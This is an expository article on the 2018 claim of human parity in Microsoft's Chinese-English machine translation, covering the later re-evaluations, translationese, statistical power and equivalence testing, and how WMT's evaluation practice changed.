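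Microsoft also trained some systems on extra sentence pairs, chosen from 100 million in UN documents, film subtitles and web pages. Many such pairs are incomplete or badly translated. To find them, Hassan and colleagues trained a network on reliable pairs to translate in both directions, then used its encoder to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A sentence and its accurate translation should have similar lists, so the team discarded pairs whose lists differed too much. Adding 35 million pairs chosen this way gave a BLEU score 0.9 points higher than adding the same number chosen by an older method.

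Finally, the team combined up to nine systems. Each supplied eight candidate translations of a sentence, and a ranking program chose among them. Its criteria included the score from the system that produced the candidate, a language model's measure of how natural the English was, and the score from a right-to-left system.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 24.2 |
| With back-translation | 25.57 |
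| With back-translation and dual learning | 26.51 |
| With back-translation, dual learning and a second decoder | 27.40 |
| With back-translation, agreement and joint training | 27.38 |
| Larger Transformer with back-translation and 35 million filtered pairs | 27.60 |
| Best combination of nine systems | 28.46 |
| Sogou, for comparison | 26.40 |

Three different methods each reached a BLEU score of about 27.5, and combining them added only about another point, so they must have corrected many of the same errors. Human judges scored only the combinations, so it is unknown how much each method improved the translations for a reader. BLEU is a doubtful guide to gains of this size. An added training step raised the BLEU score of Google's English to French system from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating from human judges went from 4.46 to 4.44.

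### How direct assessment works

Microsoft's human evaluation used direct assessment, a method that Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had designed for paid online workers and described in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* Judges at WMT had previously ranked several translations of the same sentence, but they often disagreed with one another and even with their own earlier rankings.

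Judges see only one translation per screen, because a very good translation beside it would pull its score down. The slider has no numbers, and judges cannot return to change an earlier score. To standardise a score x, the evaluators use the average μ and the standard deviation σ of all the scores from that judge:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A generous judge might average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and a strict one might average 40 with a standard deviation of 10. If the generous judge gives a translation 85 and the strict one gives it 50, both scores become 1, because each is one standard deviation above that judge's average.

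Some workers move the slider at random to earn money quickly. To catch them, evaluators mix in damaged copies of some translations. Graham and colleagues deleted words, for example four from a sentence of 9 to 15 words. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) reports that the organisers of WMT 2018 instead replaced a run of words with one from another sentence. Parts of the result are still fluent, so a judge has to read all of it to notice the damage. Evaluators discard the work of anyone who does not score the damaged copies clearly lower. This check can remove a lot of data. In Graham and colleagues' test on Spanish to English, only 35% of the batches of accuracy scores came from workers who passed. The check also tests attention more than skill, since a careful reader who misses subtle mistranslations can still notice that several words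 make no sense.

Judges at WMT usually compared each translation with a reference translation in their own language. Microsoft's judges compared it with the original Chinese sentence instead, because a faulty reference would make a good translation look wrong. Judges in an earlier evaluation had also scored more strictly when they had a reference. Microsoft had its judges score all nine translations of each sentence in a sample, and assigned three judges to each batch.

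### The scores

The nine sets included three combinations of Microsoft's systems, called Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6. Two more were new human translations that Microsoft had ordered from vendors, one done from scratch and the other by correcting the output of Google Translate. The other four were the official WMT reference and the output of Sogou, Google's public service and Microsoft's public service. The developers could not see the new human translations while they built the systems, and Christian Federmann, who was responsible for the evaluation software, did not work on the systems.

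Microsoft ran six rounds with 15 judges in each. Three rounds used the same sample of sentences, to check whether the scores were repeatable, and the other three used new samples. Microsoft then used the rank-sum test to sort the sets of translations into clusters, so that every set in a cluster scored significantly higher, at the 5% level, than every set in the clusters below. Hassan and colleagues based their claim on the combined scores from the three rounds that used the same sample.

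| Cluster | Translation | Average score (0–100) | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| 1 | New professional translation | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 |
| 2 | Corrected Google output | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | Official WMT reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Microsoft's public service | 56.0 | −0.398 |
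| 4 | Google's public service | 54.1 | −0.468 |

All three combinations met the team's statistical definition of parity by sharing the top cluster with the new professional translation. The best of them scored 13 points higher than Microsoft's public service, so the claim did not apply to what the company's customers were using. Microsoft said in its announcement that its products did not yet include the new methods.

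The separate rounds are less favourable to the machine. The next table gives the standardised scores of the professional translation and Combo-6.

| Round | Professional translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, first round | 0.186 | 0.256 |
| First sample, second round | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| First sample, third round | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Second sample | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Third sample | 0.251 | 0.147 |
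| Fourth sample | 0.254 | 0.179 |

The professional translation scored higher on average than Combo-6 in five of the six rounds, and Combo-6 leads in the combined results only because of the first round. None of the differences was significant, but with only about 600 scores per system in each round, the test could easily have missed a modest human advantage. Combining the first three rounds tripled the number of scores without adding any new sentences, and nearly all the judges were the same each time. The team thought combining scores from different samples might distort the standardisation, so it did not do this.

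### Doubts about the official reference

Hassan and colleagues ordered new translations because they did not trust the official WMT reference. They wrote that many of the crowd workers who produce references relied on online translation and seemed to have only a basic grasp of one of the two languages. They added that such workers may produce the translations even when the organisers order from a translation company. BLEU scores for Google's and Microsoft's public translation services also suggest that Google's had influenced the official reference. The two services scored almost the same against the new professional translation. Google led by 18 points when the reference was its own corrected output, as expected, but it also led by nine points against the official reference.

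The low human scores for the official reference seemed to confirm the team's doubts. In the abstract of its paper, the team reports that the system significantly exceeds "crowd-sourced non-professional translations", apparently meaning the WMT reference. According to WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), however, the organisers took equal numbers of sentences from August 2016 newspapers in each language and had them "professionally translated" into the other.

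Half of the official English reference was therefore original English journalism, as Toral and colleagues explain, and the Chinese that Microsoft's system translated was a translation of it. Any mistake in the Chinese would count against the original English. In one sentence, the Chinese version changed "Library" to "Museum" in the title of a book about the Los Angeles Central Library, so a judge who compared the English with the Chinese would find the newspaper's correct title wrong and Microsoft's "Museum" right. The official reference's low score may partly reflect poor translation into Chinese, so it is weak evidence that the system was better than crowd workers at translating into English.

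### Stated limits and the release of the data

Microsoft's researchers said that they had chosen favourable conditions. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described Chinese and English news as the "best-case situation", with plenty of training text and mostly everyday vocabulary. His colleague Ming Zhou said the team had not yet tested the system on news as it came out. The team also checked Combo-6's sentences for errors. Besides wrong and missing words, it found grammatical errors in 6.3% of the sentences and mistakes in names in 4.4%. The team did not publish a matching count for the human translators, so it is unclear whether the translators made the same kinds of errors.

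Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), who had criticised the claim, acknowledged that Microsoft's evaluation followed the field's best practices at the time, so their objections applied to the usual methods as well as to Microsoft. Toral and colleagues noted that Microsoft's paper did not explain how the judges were chosen or how well they knew the two languages, and gave no figures for how far they agreed.

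Hassan and colleagues released the two new human translations, the output of their three combined systems and every score from the six rounds, with an anonymous code for each judge, so that outsiders could check the claim. Within months, two groups had used the material to argue that human translators were still ahead. Toral and colleagues wrote that their paper would not have been possible without Microsoft's work.

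## Why did re-evaluations of the 2018 translation claim find a gap?

Both groups that challenged Microsoft's claim had new judges compare the system's output with the professional translation Microsoft had ordered. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested whether judges reach a different verdict when they read whole articles instead of single sentences. Toral and colleagues tested whether the verdict depends on a text's original language and on whether the judges are translators. Both groups found the human translation better under the conditions they considered fairest. But each group changed several parts of Microsoft's procedure at once, which makes it harder to tell which changes mattered.

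### Single sentences and whole articles

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* used eight professional translators as judges, hired through the online marketplace ProZ, with an average of 13.7 years of experience. The texts came from the 123 articles in the test set that were originally written in Chinese. Each judge saw two English versions of a text, one by a human professional and one by Combo-6, Microsoft's best system, and chose the better one or called a tie without knowing which was which.

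Four translators saw both the Chinese and the English and judged adequacy (faithfulness to the source). The other four saw only the English and judged fluency. Each translator judged 50 whole articles, averaging about eight sentences, and 104 single sentences in random order. To catch careless judges, the team added texts with most of the words in one version shuffled. It replaced one translator who did badly on these, and the others failed to pick the intact version in only 6 of 168 cases.

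| Judgment | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | None (p = 0.244) |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | p < 0.05 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | p < 0.01 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | p < 0.001 |

The last column gives the probability (p) that the votes would split at least this unevenly if the translators had no real preference. It comes from a sign test, which ignores ties. For the adequacy of whole articles, the votes were 104 to 74 in favour of the human translation.

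Context matters because Combo-6 translated every sentence separately, while a human translator can consider the whole article. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the professional translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Combo-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of these sentences may find the name odd, but can't tell that it keeps changing.

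*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of the two groups and added new experiments and examples. In one article, Combo-6 translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, one sentence later, as "2016 Python Cultural Festival". In another, its translation referred to a female Olympic shooter and her family as "Zhang Binbin and his family". The Chinese sentence has no pronoun, so a translator must learn her sex from elsewhere, and "his" looks fine to a judge who sees only that sentence.

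The size of the context effect is uncertain. The team discarded the single-sentence judgments of two of the four adequacy judges because some of the sentences came from articles those judges had also read. Of the other two, one preferred the machine translation by 59 votes to 42 and the other was evenly split. The discarded judgments favoured the human translation by 98 to 76. If all four judges are counted, the single-sentence result is still a tie (184 votes for the human and 179 for the machine), but the shift between sentences and articles is only about 60% as large as it is with two.

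The clear human lead in fluency surprised the team, because earlier research had found that fluency was the main strength of neural translation. The judges' native languages may explain this. Machine translation tends to follow the wording of the source more closely than human translators do, and most of the adequacy judges were native Chinese speakers. They may have been more comfortable with English that resembled Chinese than were the native English speakers who judged fluency.

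### Chinese text that began as English

Toral and colleagues tested whether it mattered that half of Microsoft's Chinese sentences had been translated from English. They used 41 articles first written in Chinese (299 sentences) and eight first written in English (204 sentences). Five judges ranked three English versions of each sentence: the professional translation, Combo-6's and Google's. The judges worked through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences immediately before and after the current one. Two judges were professional translators. The other three, whom the team called non-experts, were language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese and had advanced English.

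A program called TrueSkill converted the rankings into one score for each version. The scores are relative, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Texts and judges | Human | Microsoft | Google | Significant difference between human and Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts, all judges | 1.587 | 1.231 | −2.819 | Yes |
| First written in English, all judges | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 | No |
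| First written in Chinese, all judges | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, professionals | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 | Yes |
| First written in Chinese, non-experts | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 | No |

The human translation was clearly ahead on texts first written in Chinese, but not on texts first written in English. Toral and colleagues attribute this to translationese, the unusual features of translated text. Such text is often simpler than an original and closer to the language it came from. For example, a translator may use the same word for several synonyms in the original. In samples of equal length, the original Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of different words to total words than the translated Chinese. Its sentences were also about 19% longer.

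One of the English originals reads "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). The Chinese translator translated "cozy makeover" literally, although the Chinese adjective cannot describe a makeover. Combo-6 translated the Chinese back into English as "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which is close to the original. The Chinese was poor, but it followed the English so closely that it was easy to translate back.

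*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found the same pattern in the scores that Microsoft collected from its own crowd workers, after separating them by the original language of the text.

| Language of the original | Different sentences scored | Professional translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
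| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The tie Microsoft reported therefore averaged a human lead on one half of the material and a machine lead on the other. Combo-6 scored 9.5 points higher on translated Chinese than on original Chinese, while the professional scored only 2.9 points higher. Toral and colleagues had analysed the same scores with a statistical model that allowed for sentence length and differences between judges. They found a human lead of about five points on original Chinese. This lead was significant when they modelled that half separately (p < 0.05) and narrowly missed significance when they modelled both halves together (p = 0.06).

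Ninety-two sentences are a small sample, but Graham and colleagues found a similar effect across the systems that took part in WMT in 2017 and 2018. Nearly every system scored higher when the source text was itself a translation. The average difference was 3.6 points for Chinese to English, and across language pairs it ranged from 1.7 (Russian to English) to 18 (English to Latvian). This had little effect on comparisons between machines, because nearly all of them benefited and their ranking usually changed little. It matters more in comparisons with human translators if the human score rises much less, as it did in Microsoft's data.

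Poor translation into Chinese may partly explain the low score of the official WMT reference. But on texts first written in Chinese, which don't have this problem, the official reference scored 61.1, still below Combo-6's 64.3, so the official translators probably did worse than the machine on these sentences.

### Judges who translate for a living

On texts first written in Chinese, professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine than the non-experts did, and they agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.254 for the two professionals and 0.130 for the non-experts, and no pair of non-experts reached the professionals' level. Even 0.254 is low, so the professionals also often disagreed about which translation was better.

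Toral and colleagues think non-experts overlook small errors, and one sentence about a public talk on the Los Angeles Central Library illustrates this. The human translation left out the words "downtown" and "history" and misspelt "Angeles" as "Angles". The machine system, Combo-6, got all three right, though it put a future event in the past. Both professionals ranked Combo-6's translation above the human one, while two of the three non-experts ranked them equal. Lenient judges can therefore miss faults in human translations too. This narrows the gap between any two translations and favours the worse one.

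The two groups of judges differed in native language as well as expertise. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker. If the non-experts preferred more literal English, that could also have narrowed the gap they found. The groups were so small that one unusual judge could have changed the result. The non-experts also differed from Microsoft's judges, who were bilingual crowd workers.

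### The quality of the human translation

A machine reaches parity more easily if the human translation is poor. For the sentence about the loft, Microsoft's vendor supplied "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". This omits the loft, and both professional judges preferred the machine's version. Toral and colleagues found many grammatical errors and mistranslations in the part of the vendor's translation they examined. They suspected that an inexperienced translator had produced it, or that someone had lightly corrected a machine's output, but they had no direct evidence of either.

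Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the original Chinese articles from a different vendor, which had a native speaker of English revise it heavily for fluency. Professional judges comparing whole articles preferred the first translation for adequacy, or faithfulness to the source, by 64% of votes to 27%. The difference in fluency was not significant. In one article about Apple, the revised version left out the word "recently", which the machine translation included.

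The second translation also did worse than the first against Combo-6. On the adequacy of whole articles, it led by 50% to 41%, which was not significant, while the first translation's lead of 52% to 37% was. These results are close, so the direct comparison between the two human translations is better evidence that the revision did harm. On single sentences, the second translation led Combo-6 by 46.6% to 34.6%. Läubli and colleagues treat this difference as not significant either, but with 416 judgments, a sign test on those shares gives p < 0.01.

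Läubli and colleagues also counted errors in 150 sentences, this time in the human translations as well as Combo-6's. One member of the team, a native speaker of both languages, checked all three translations in context without knowing which was which. The table lists each kind of error and the number of sentences that contained it.

| Error | First human translation | Second human translation | Combo-6 |
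|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Other error visible only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The machine translation had significantly more wrong words and word-order errors than either human translation. The second human translation had the most missing words, as expected after heavy revision. Some of the machine's errors in names also came from inconsistency between sentences, so context mattered more often than the context row shows.

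Microsoft found wrong words in 7.64% of Combo-6's sentences. Läubli and colleagues used a classification based on Microsoft's and found them in 57% of Combo-6's sentences and 34% of those in the better human translation. The samples differed, but Läubli and colleagues' checker was evidently much stricter as well. A machine translation's error count therefore means little unless the same person has also checked a human translation.

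### What favours the original claim

Microsoft had claimed parity in how accurately its system translated single sentences. The professional translators in Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's experiment did not contradict that claim. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, they chose Combo-6 slightly more often than Microsoft's professional translation, even though all the texts were first written in Chinese and the translators could compare the two versions side by side. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk said that their experiment was not a direct replication and that a different result did not imply a mistake by Microsoft.

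This tie seems to conflict with Microsoft's own scores, in which crowd workers preferred the human translation on original Chinese. If translationese alone had produced the 2018 result, professionals judging single Chinese sentences should have preferred the human version too. Both samples are small, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, using expert judges or original Chinese texts does not reliably reveal a gap in adequacy when the judges see one sentence at a time.

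Graham and colleagues agreed that the two groups were right to remove translated source texts and add context, but criticised other parts of their method. Each group had relied on a handful of judges who often disagreed, and had asked for rankings, a method that WMT no longer used. Neither had worked out how many sentences such a test needs, and Graham and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a larger sample. Random disagreement between judges makes a real preference harder to detect, so it doesn't easily explain a significant one. The small number of judges is a bigger worry, because four or five people may share tastes that most translators don't have.

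### The recommendations and what WMT adopted

In 2020, Läubli and colleagues turned these results into five recommendations for anyone who wants to test parity.

| Recommendation | Experiment behind it | Practice at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Use professional translators as judges | Professionals ranked the human translation significantly higher; non-experts did not | Adopted by 2024 |
| Evaluate documents, not sentences | Adequacy judges preferred the human translation only for whole articles | Partly adopted in 2019, and extended since |
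| Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy | Judges who saw only the English preferred the human translation in every comparison | No separate fluency score |
| Do not revise reference translations heavily for fluency | The heavily revised translation was less faithful than the first | Translators worked from scratch in 2019; many edited machine output in 2026 |
| Use texts first written in the source language | The human lead disappeared on texts first written in English | Adopted in 2019 |

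WMT changed the source texts first. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reports that almost all of that year's test sets contained only text originally written in the source language. Judges scored each article's sentences in order, but most judges were still crowd workers, and the rest were machine translation researchers.

In 2018, a system from Charles University in Prague significantly outscored the human translation from English to Czech, but under the new procedure in 2019 the same system scored significantly below the human translation. The human lead was also roughly two to three times as large when judges scored whole documents as when they scored isolated sentences.

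Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that WMT was using professional annotators and keeping paragraphs intact by 2024. They cite the 2018 re-evaluation by Toral and colleagues and the 2020 recommendations by Läubli and colleagues among their reasons for avoiding translated source texts. In 2025, WMT supplied the source texts as whole documents, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

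Most recent WMT evaluations still do not score fluency separately. Annotators mark minor and major errors and then give each translation one overall score from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Its guidelines mention both meaning and naturalness, but a single number cannot show that a translation is strong in one and weak in the other. This may matter more now than in 2018. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had professional linguists re-examine English to Russian translations from WMT 2024, and concluded that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but still less fluent.

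Side-by-side comparison has also returned. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations either one at a time or several at once. With three at once, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. WMT chose side-by-side scoring for 2026, with the surrounding document visible (WMT26, 2026).

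The human translations have moved in the opposite direction, towards greater reliance on machine output. In 2019, WMT told translators to work from scratch, without editing machine output, and to stay as close to the original as fluent language allowed. WMT26's organisers (2026) instead encouraged translators to edit machine output, and planned no human reference for many language pairs. This may save money, but a comparison with an edited machine translation cannot show how a machine compares with a person who works from scratch.

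Parity claims continued after WMT removed translated source texts. In its 2019 results, a Facebook system ranked ahead of the human translation from English to German, and level with it from English to Russian and German to English. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, tested these results on about 300 sentences in each direction. The judges included translators and non-translators, and all could consult the full source document.

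For English to German, the translators preferred the human version in 36.9% of cases and the machine version in 34.9%, a difference that was not significant. The system had therefore reached parity by Microsoft's 2018 definition, though it no longer appeared better than a person. For English to Russian, the translators preferred the human version by 42.3% to 34.4%, and the non-translators preferred it by a slightly wider margin, so experts do not always find a larger gap.

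WMT had two human translations for German to English, and had used one as the reference for scoring the other. Toral's two translators found the machine about equal to the reference but clearly worse than the other human translation, so the verdict on parity depended on which human translation the machine was compared with.

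## When does a statistical tie show parity?

Toral concluded that Facebook's English to German system had reached parity because neither the translators nor the non-translators who judged it had a significant preference. But the non-translators chose the machine translation in 42.3% of cases and the human one in 36.7% (p = 0.06). About a tenth more votes with the same split would have made their preference for the machine significant, so the tie depended partly on how many votes Toral had collected.

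A non-significant result does not confirm that there is no difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Treating it as confirmation is a common mistake outside machine translation too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had inferred the absence of an effect from a non-significant result.

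### Missing a real difference

A type I error is finding a difference that does not exist, and the usual 5% threshold limits how often this happens. A type II error is missing a difference that does exist. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power, a common target, misses that difference one time in five. Most researchers hope to find a difference, so a type II error disappoints them, but under the 2018 definition of parity it counts as a success.

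Suppose that human translations are truly 3 points better than a machine's on a 100-point scale, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. If one group of judgments covers the human translations and an independent group covers the machine's, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090 judgments

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many judgments.

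With only 200 judgments in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points. The observed gap must reach 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points to be significant, well above the true gap. The power is about 22%, so about 78% of such studies would end in a tie even though the machine is worse. If careless judging raised the standard deviation to 35 points, even the study with 1,090 judgments per group would end in a tie about half the time.

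The standard deviation in this example is slightly low. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, give figures equivalent to 26 to 29 points for WMT's crowd workers and for professional annotators. They also analysed 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had made between pairs of systems over two years, with about 600 judgments per system. For English to French, the comparisons reliably detected differences of 3.8 points or more, but half of the observed differences were 1.2 points or less. In most language pairs, fewer than half of the comparisons were significant. Federmann had worked on the 2018 parity evaluation. He and his colleagues concluded that some differences between good systems are too small to detect at any realistic cost.

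### Ties within a cluster

The clusters in the 2018 results depended on sample size in the same way. In Microsoft's second round of judging, the professional translation's standardised score was 0.079 higher than the corrected Google output's. With about 600 scores for each, both were in the top cluster. When Hassan and colleagues combined three rounds, the gap was again 0.079, but with about 1,800 scores for each, the corrected output fell to the second cluster. On two other samples, the professional translation led Microsoft's Combo-6 by about as much or more, but Microsoft judged each sample only once, so both results were ties.

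Two sets of translations can share a cluster even when the difference between them is significant. Suppose systems A, B and C score 80, 78 and 76, and a gap has to reach 3 points to be significant. A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either. Since every system in a cluster must be significantly better than every system below it, all three stay together. In Microsoft's first round, the team wrote that its systems had outperformed the corrected Google output, yet its results put both in the top cluster. The professional translation ranked between them and probably kept them in one cluster, as B does in the example.

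### The power of the 2018 tests

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied power analysis to both the parity claim and the studies that had challenged it. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 scores for each set of translations, but some of these were for items used only to check the judges. The rest covered just 181 sentences, each scored about nine times.

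Graham and colleagues express the gap between two systems as the probability that a translation from one scores lower than a translation from the other, where 0.5 means no difference. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, a probability of 0.47 corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 points and 0.44 to about 5.3 points. The table gives some of their results, including rows from the longer version they released in 2019.

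| Different texts scored | Power if the probability is 0.47 | Power if it is 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 8% | 19% |
| 110 | 12% | 34% |
| 385 | 30% | 82% |
| 880 | 59% | 99% |
| 1,485 | 81% | over 99% |

The probability was about 0.44 for Microsoft's human translation and one of its systems on original Chinese. Graham and colleagues therefore set 385 different sentences as the minimum for a new evaluation. Microsoft had only 92 sentences of original Chinese, and even a test with 385 would usually miss a gap of 3 points.

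Graham and colleagues also criticised the re-evaluations on statistical grounds. They wrote that Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had included as few as 55 documents, which gives very low power to detect a small gap. That figure seems to be the number each judge saw, 50 articles and five attention checks. The judges together saw 100 different articles, but the table shows that this would not have raised the power much. Toral and colleagues had used TrueSkill, which is designed to rank systems from as few judgments as possible, and Graham and colleagues doubted that its clusters were comparable with those of a standard significance test.

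The critics found a significant preference for human translation in whole articles, and low power does not invalidate that result. Low power does affect their argument about context, which relies on a significant result for articles and a non-significant one for single sentences. Two such results can differ by chance, so the proper test compares them directly. If each vote is treated as independent, that comparison gives p ≈ 0.01 with the two sentence judges the team kept and p ≈ 0.09 with all four. Läubli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had used few judges, and called for experiments with more judges, languages and kinds of text.

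### The repeat evaluation

Graham and colleagues then reran the comparison using only articles first written in Chinese. Crowd workers scored each article's sentences in order, each from 0 to 100, and then scored the article as a whole. The 131 workers produced 13,214 scores, and the team kept the 6,606 from workers who passed its quality checks.

| Translation | Average sentence score | Different sentences | Average article score | Different articles |
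|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translation | 80.3 | 902 | 78.9 | 114 |
| Corrected Google output | 76.6 | 904 | 77.5 | 107 |
| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 863 | 76.0 | 106 |

The professional translation was significantly better than both of the others on sentence scores. Graham and colleagues concluded that Combo-6 had not achieved parity on this test, but added that their result did not rule out parity for other systems. They used crowd workers and direct assessment, as Microsoft had, so neither expert judges nor ranking can explain the professional translation's lead.

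The article scores ended in a three-way tie, although the professional translation led Combo-6 by 2.9 points. Graham and colleagues had expected a tie from their power analysis, and included the article scores to show that such a tie is not evidence of parity. Under Microsoft's definition, whether the same workers found parity in the same translations would have depended on which of their scores one used.

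The 2019 version ends with a nine-point checklist, which the 2020 version omits:

1. Avoid source texts that are themselves translations.
2. Use judges who agree well, or a method known to give repeatable results.
3. Draw conclusions only about the amount of context the judges saw.
4. Draw conclusions only about the languages tested.
5. Draw conclusions only about the kind of text tested.
6. Plan the number of different translations in advance, for at least 80% power, and use that number in the significance test.
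7. Report the number of judgments separately.
8. Compare systems by a meaningful overall statistic.
9. Form clusters with a standard significance test.

The sixth point would have prevented the weakest ties, but the list includes no maximum gap that would still count as parity. Power always refers to a gap of a particular size, so "80% power" has no definite meaning until that size is specified.

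### Why judgments are not independent

The formula for sample size assumes that every judgment provides separate evidence. Nine scores for one sentence do not, since an unusually easy sentence will raise all nine. If N is the total number of judgments, r the number per sentence, and ρ the correlation between two judgments of the same sentence, then the judgments are worth about

N / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

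independent ones. Wei and colleagues attribute 23% of the variance in WMT's 2021 crowd scores to real differences between translations and the rest to the judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.23. At that value, Microsoft's 828 scores for 92 Chinese sentences were worth about 290 independent judgments. Counting all 828 exaggerates the evidence, while counting only 92, as Graham and colleagues recommend, is overcautious.

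Sentences from the same article are also related, because they share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a translator. The roughly 900 sentences in the repeat evaluation came from just over 100 articles, or about eight per article. If the correlation within an article were only 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 530 independent sentences. Scores from the same judge are related too, because they reflect that person's tastes even after standardisation.

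### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. Drug researchers developed the method to show that a cheaper medicine works as well as an existing one. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. Lakens explains that, at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

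In the example with a standard deviation of 25, suppose the margin is 3 points. With 200 judgments per group, the interval extends 4.1 points on either side of the observed difference. It can never fit inside the margin, even if the two averages are identical. If human and machine are truly equal, an 80% chance of demonstrating it requires

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,190 judgments per group

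A study can have four outcomes when one combines this test with the usual one.

| Judgments per group | Observed human lead | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | −3.1 to 5.1 | Inconclusive |
| 1,200 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 | Equivalent |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Humans better, but by too little to matter |
| 1,200 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 | Humans better, perhaps by enough to matter |

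Under Microsoft's definition, the first two rows count as parity and the third does not, even though the third row has the strongest evidence that the gap is small. A company that relied on this definition would have a reason to stop collecting judgments early.

The same test, with the rough correction for repeated judgments, gives different results on Microsoft's 2018 scores depending on which sentences are included. Over all 181 sentences, Combo-6 led by 0.5 points, with an interval of about −1.9 to 2.9, which just fits inside a 3-point margin. On the 92 sentences first written in Chinese, the professional translation led by 2.8 points, with an interval of about −0.6 to 6.2, which extends beyond that margin. An equivalence test would therefore not have corrected for the translated source texts, but the parity claim would have failed the test on suitable texts.

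### Who should choose the margin?

Parity claims usually need only the side of the test that checks whether the machine is meaningfully worse, because a better machine doesn't undermine the claim. Researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and medical studies of translation already use it. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions for patients leaving hospital. The AI translations were non-inferior on some measures in Spanish, but consistently inferior in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

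*Evaluating LingualAI* (2026) compared an English-Spanish translation system with certified medical interpreters, using a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 points on a five-point scale. For patients' statements, the system was non-inferior in accuracy and meaning. In overall quality, the interpreters led by 0.58 points, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.72, entirely above the margin.

When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. That is reasonable for exploratory psychology but a poor rule for parity claims, because it gives smaller studies wider margins. With 100 judgments per group, the margin would be 0.414 standard deviations, or about 10 points in the example. In 2018, Microsoft presented Combo-6's lead of less than 7 points over Sogou's system as a clear improvement.

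Developers benefit from a wide margin, so it is better for the people whom errors would affect, or someone acting for them, to choose it before anyone sees the scores. They may need more than one margin, because an average loss of 3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that every translation is slightly clumsier or that 3 in 100 fall from perfect to worthless. A news site might accept either, but a hospital would need a separate and much stricter limit on dangerous mistakes.

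## Why do crowd workers and experts rank people and machines differently?

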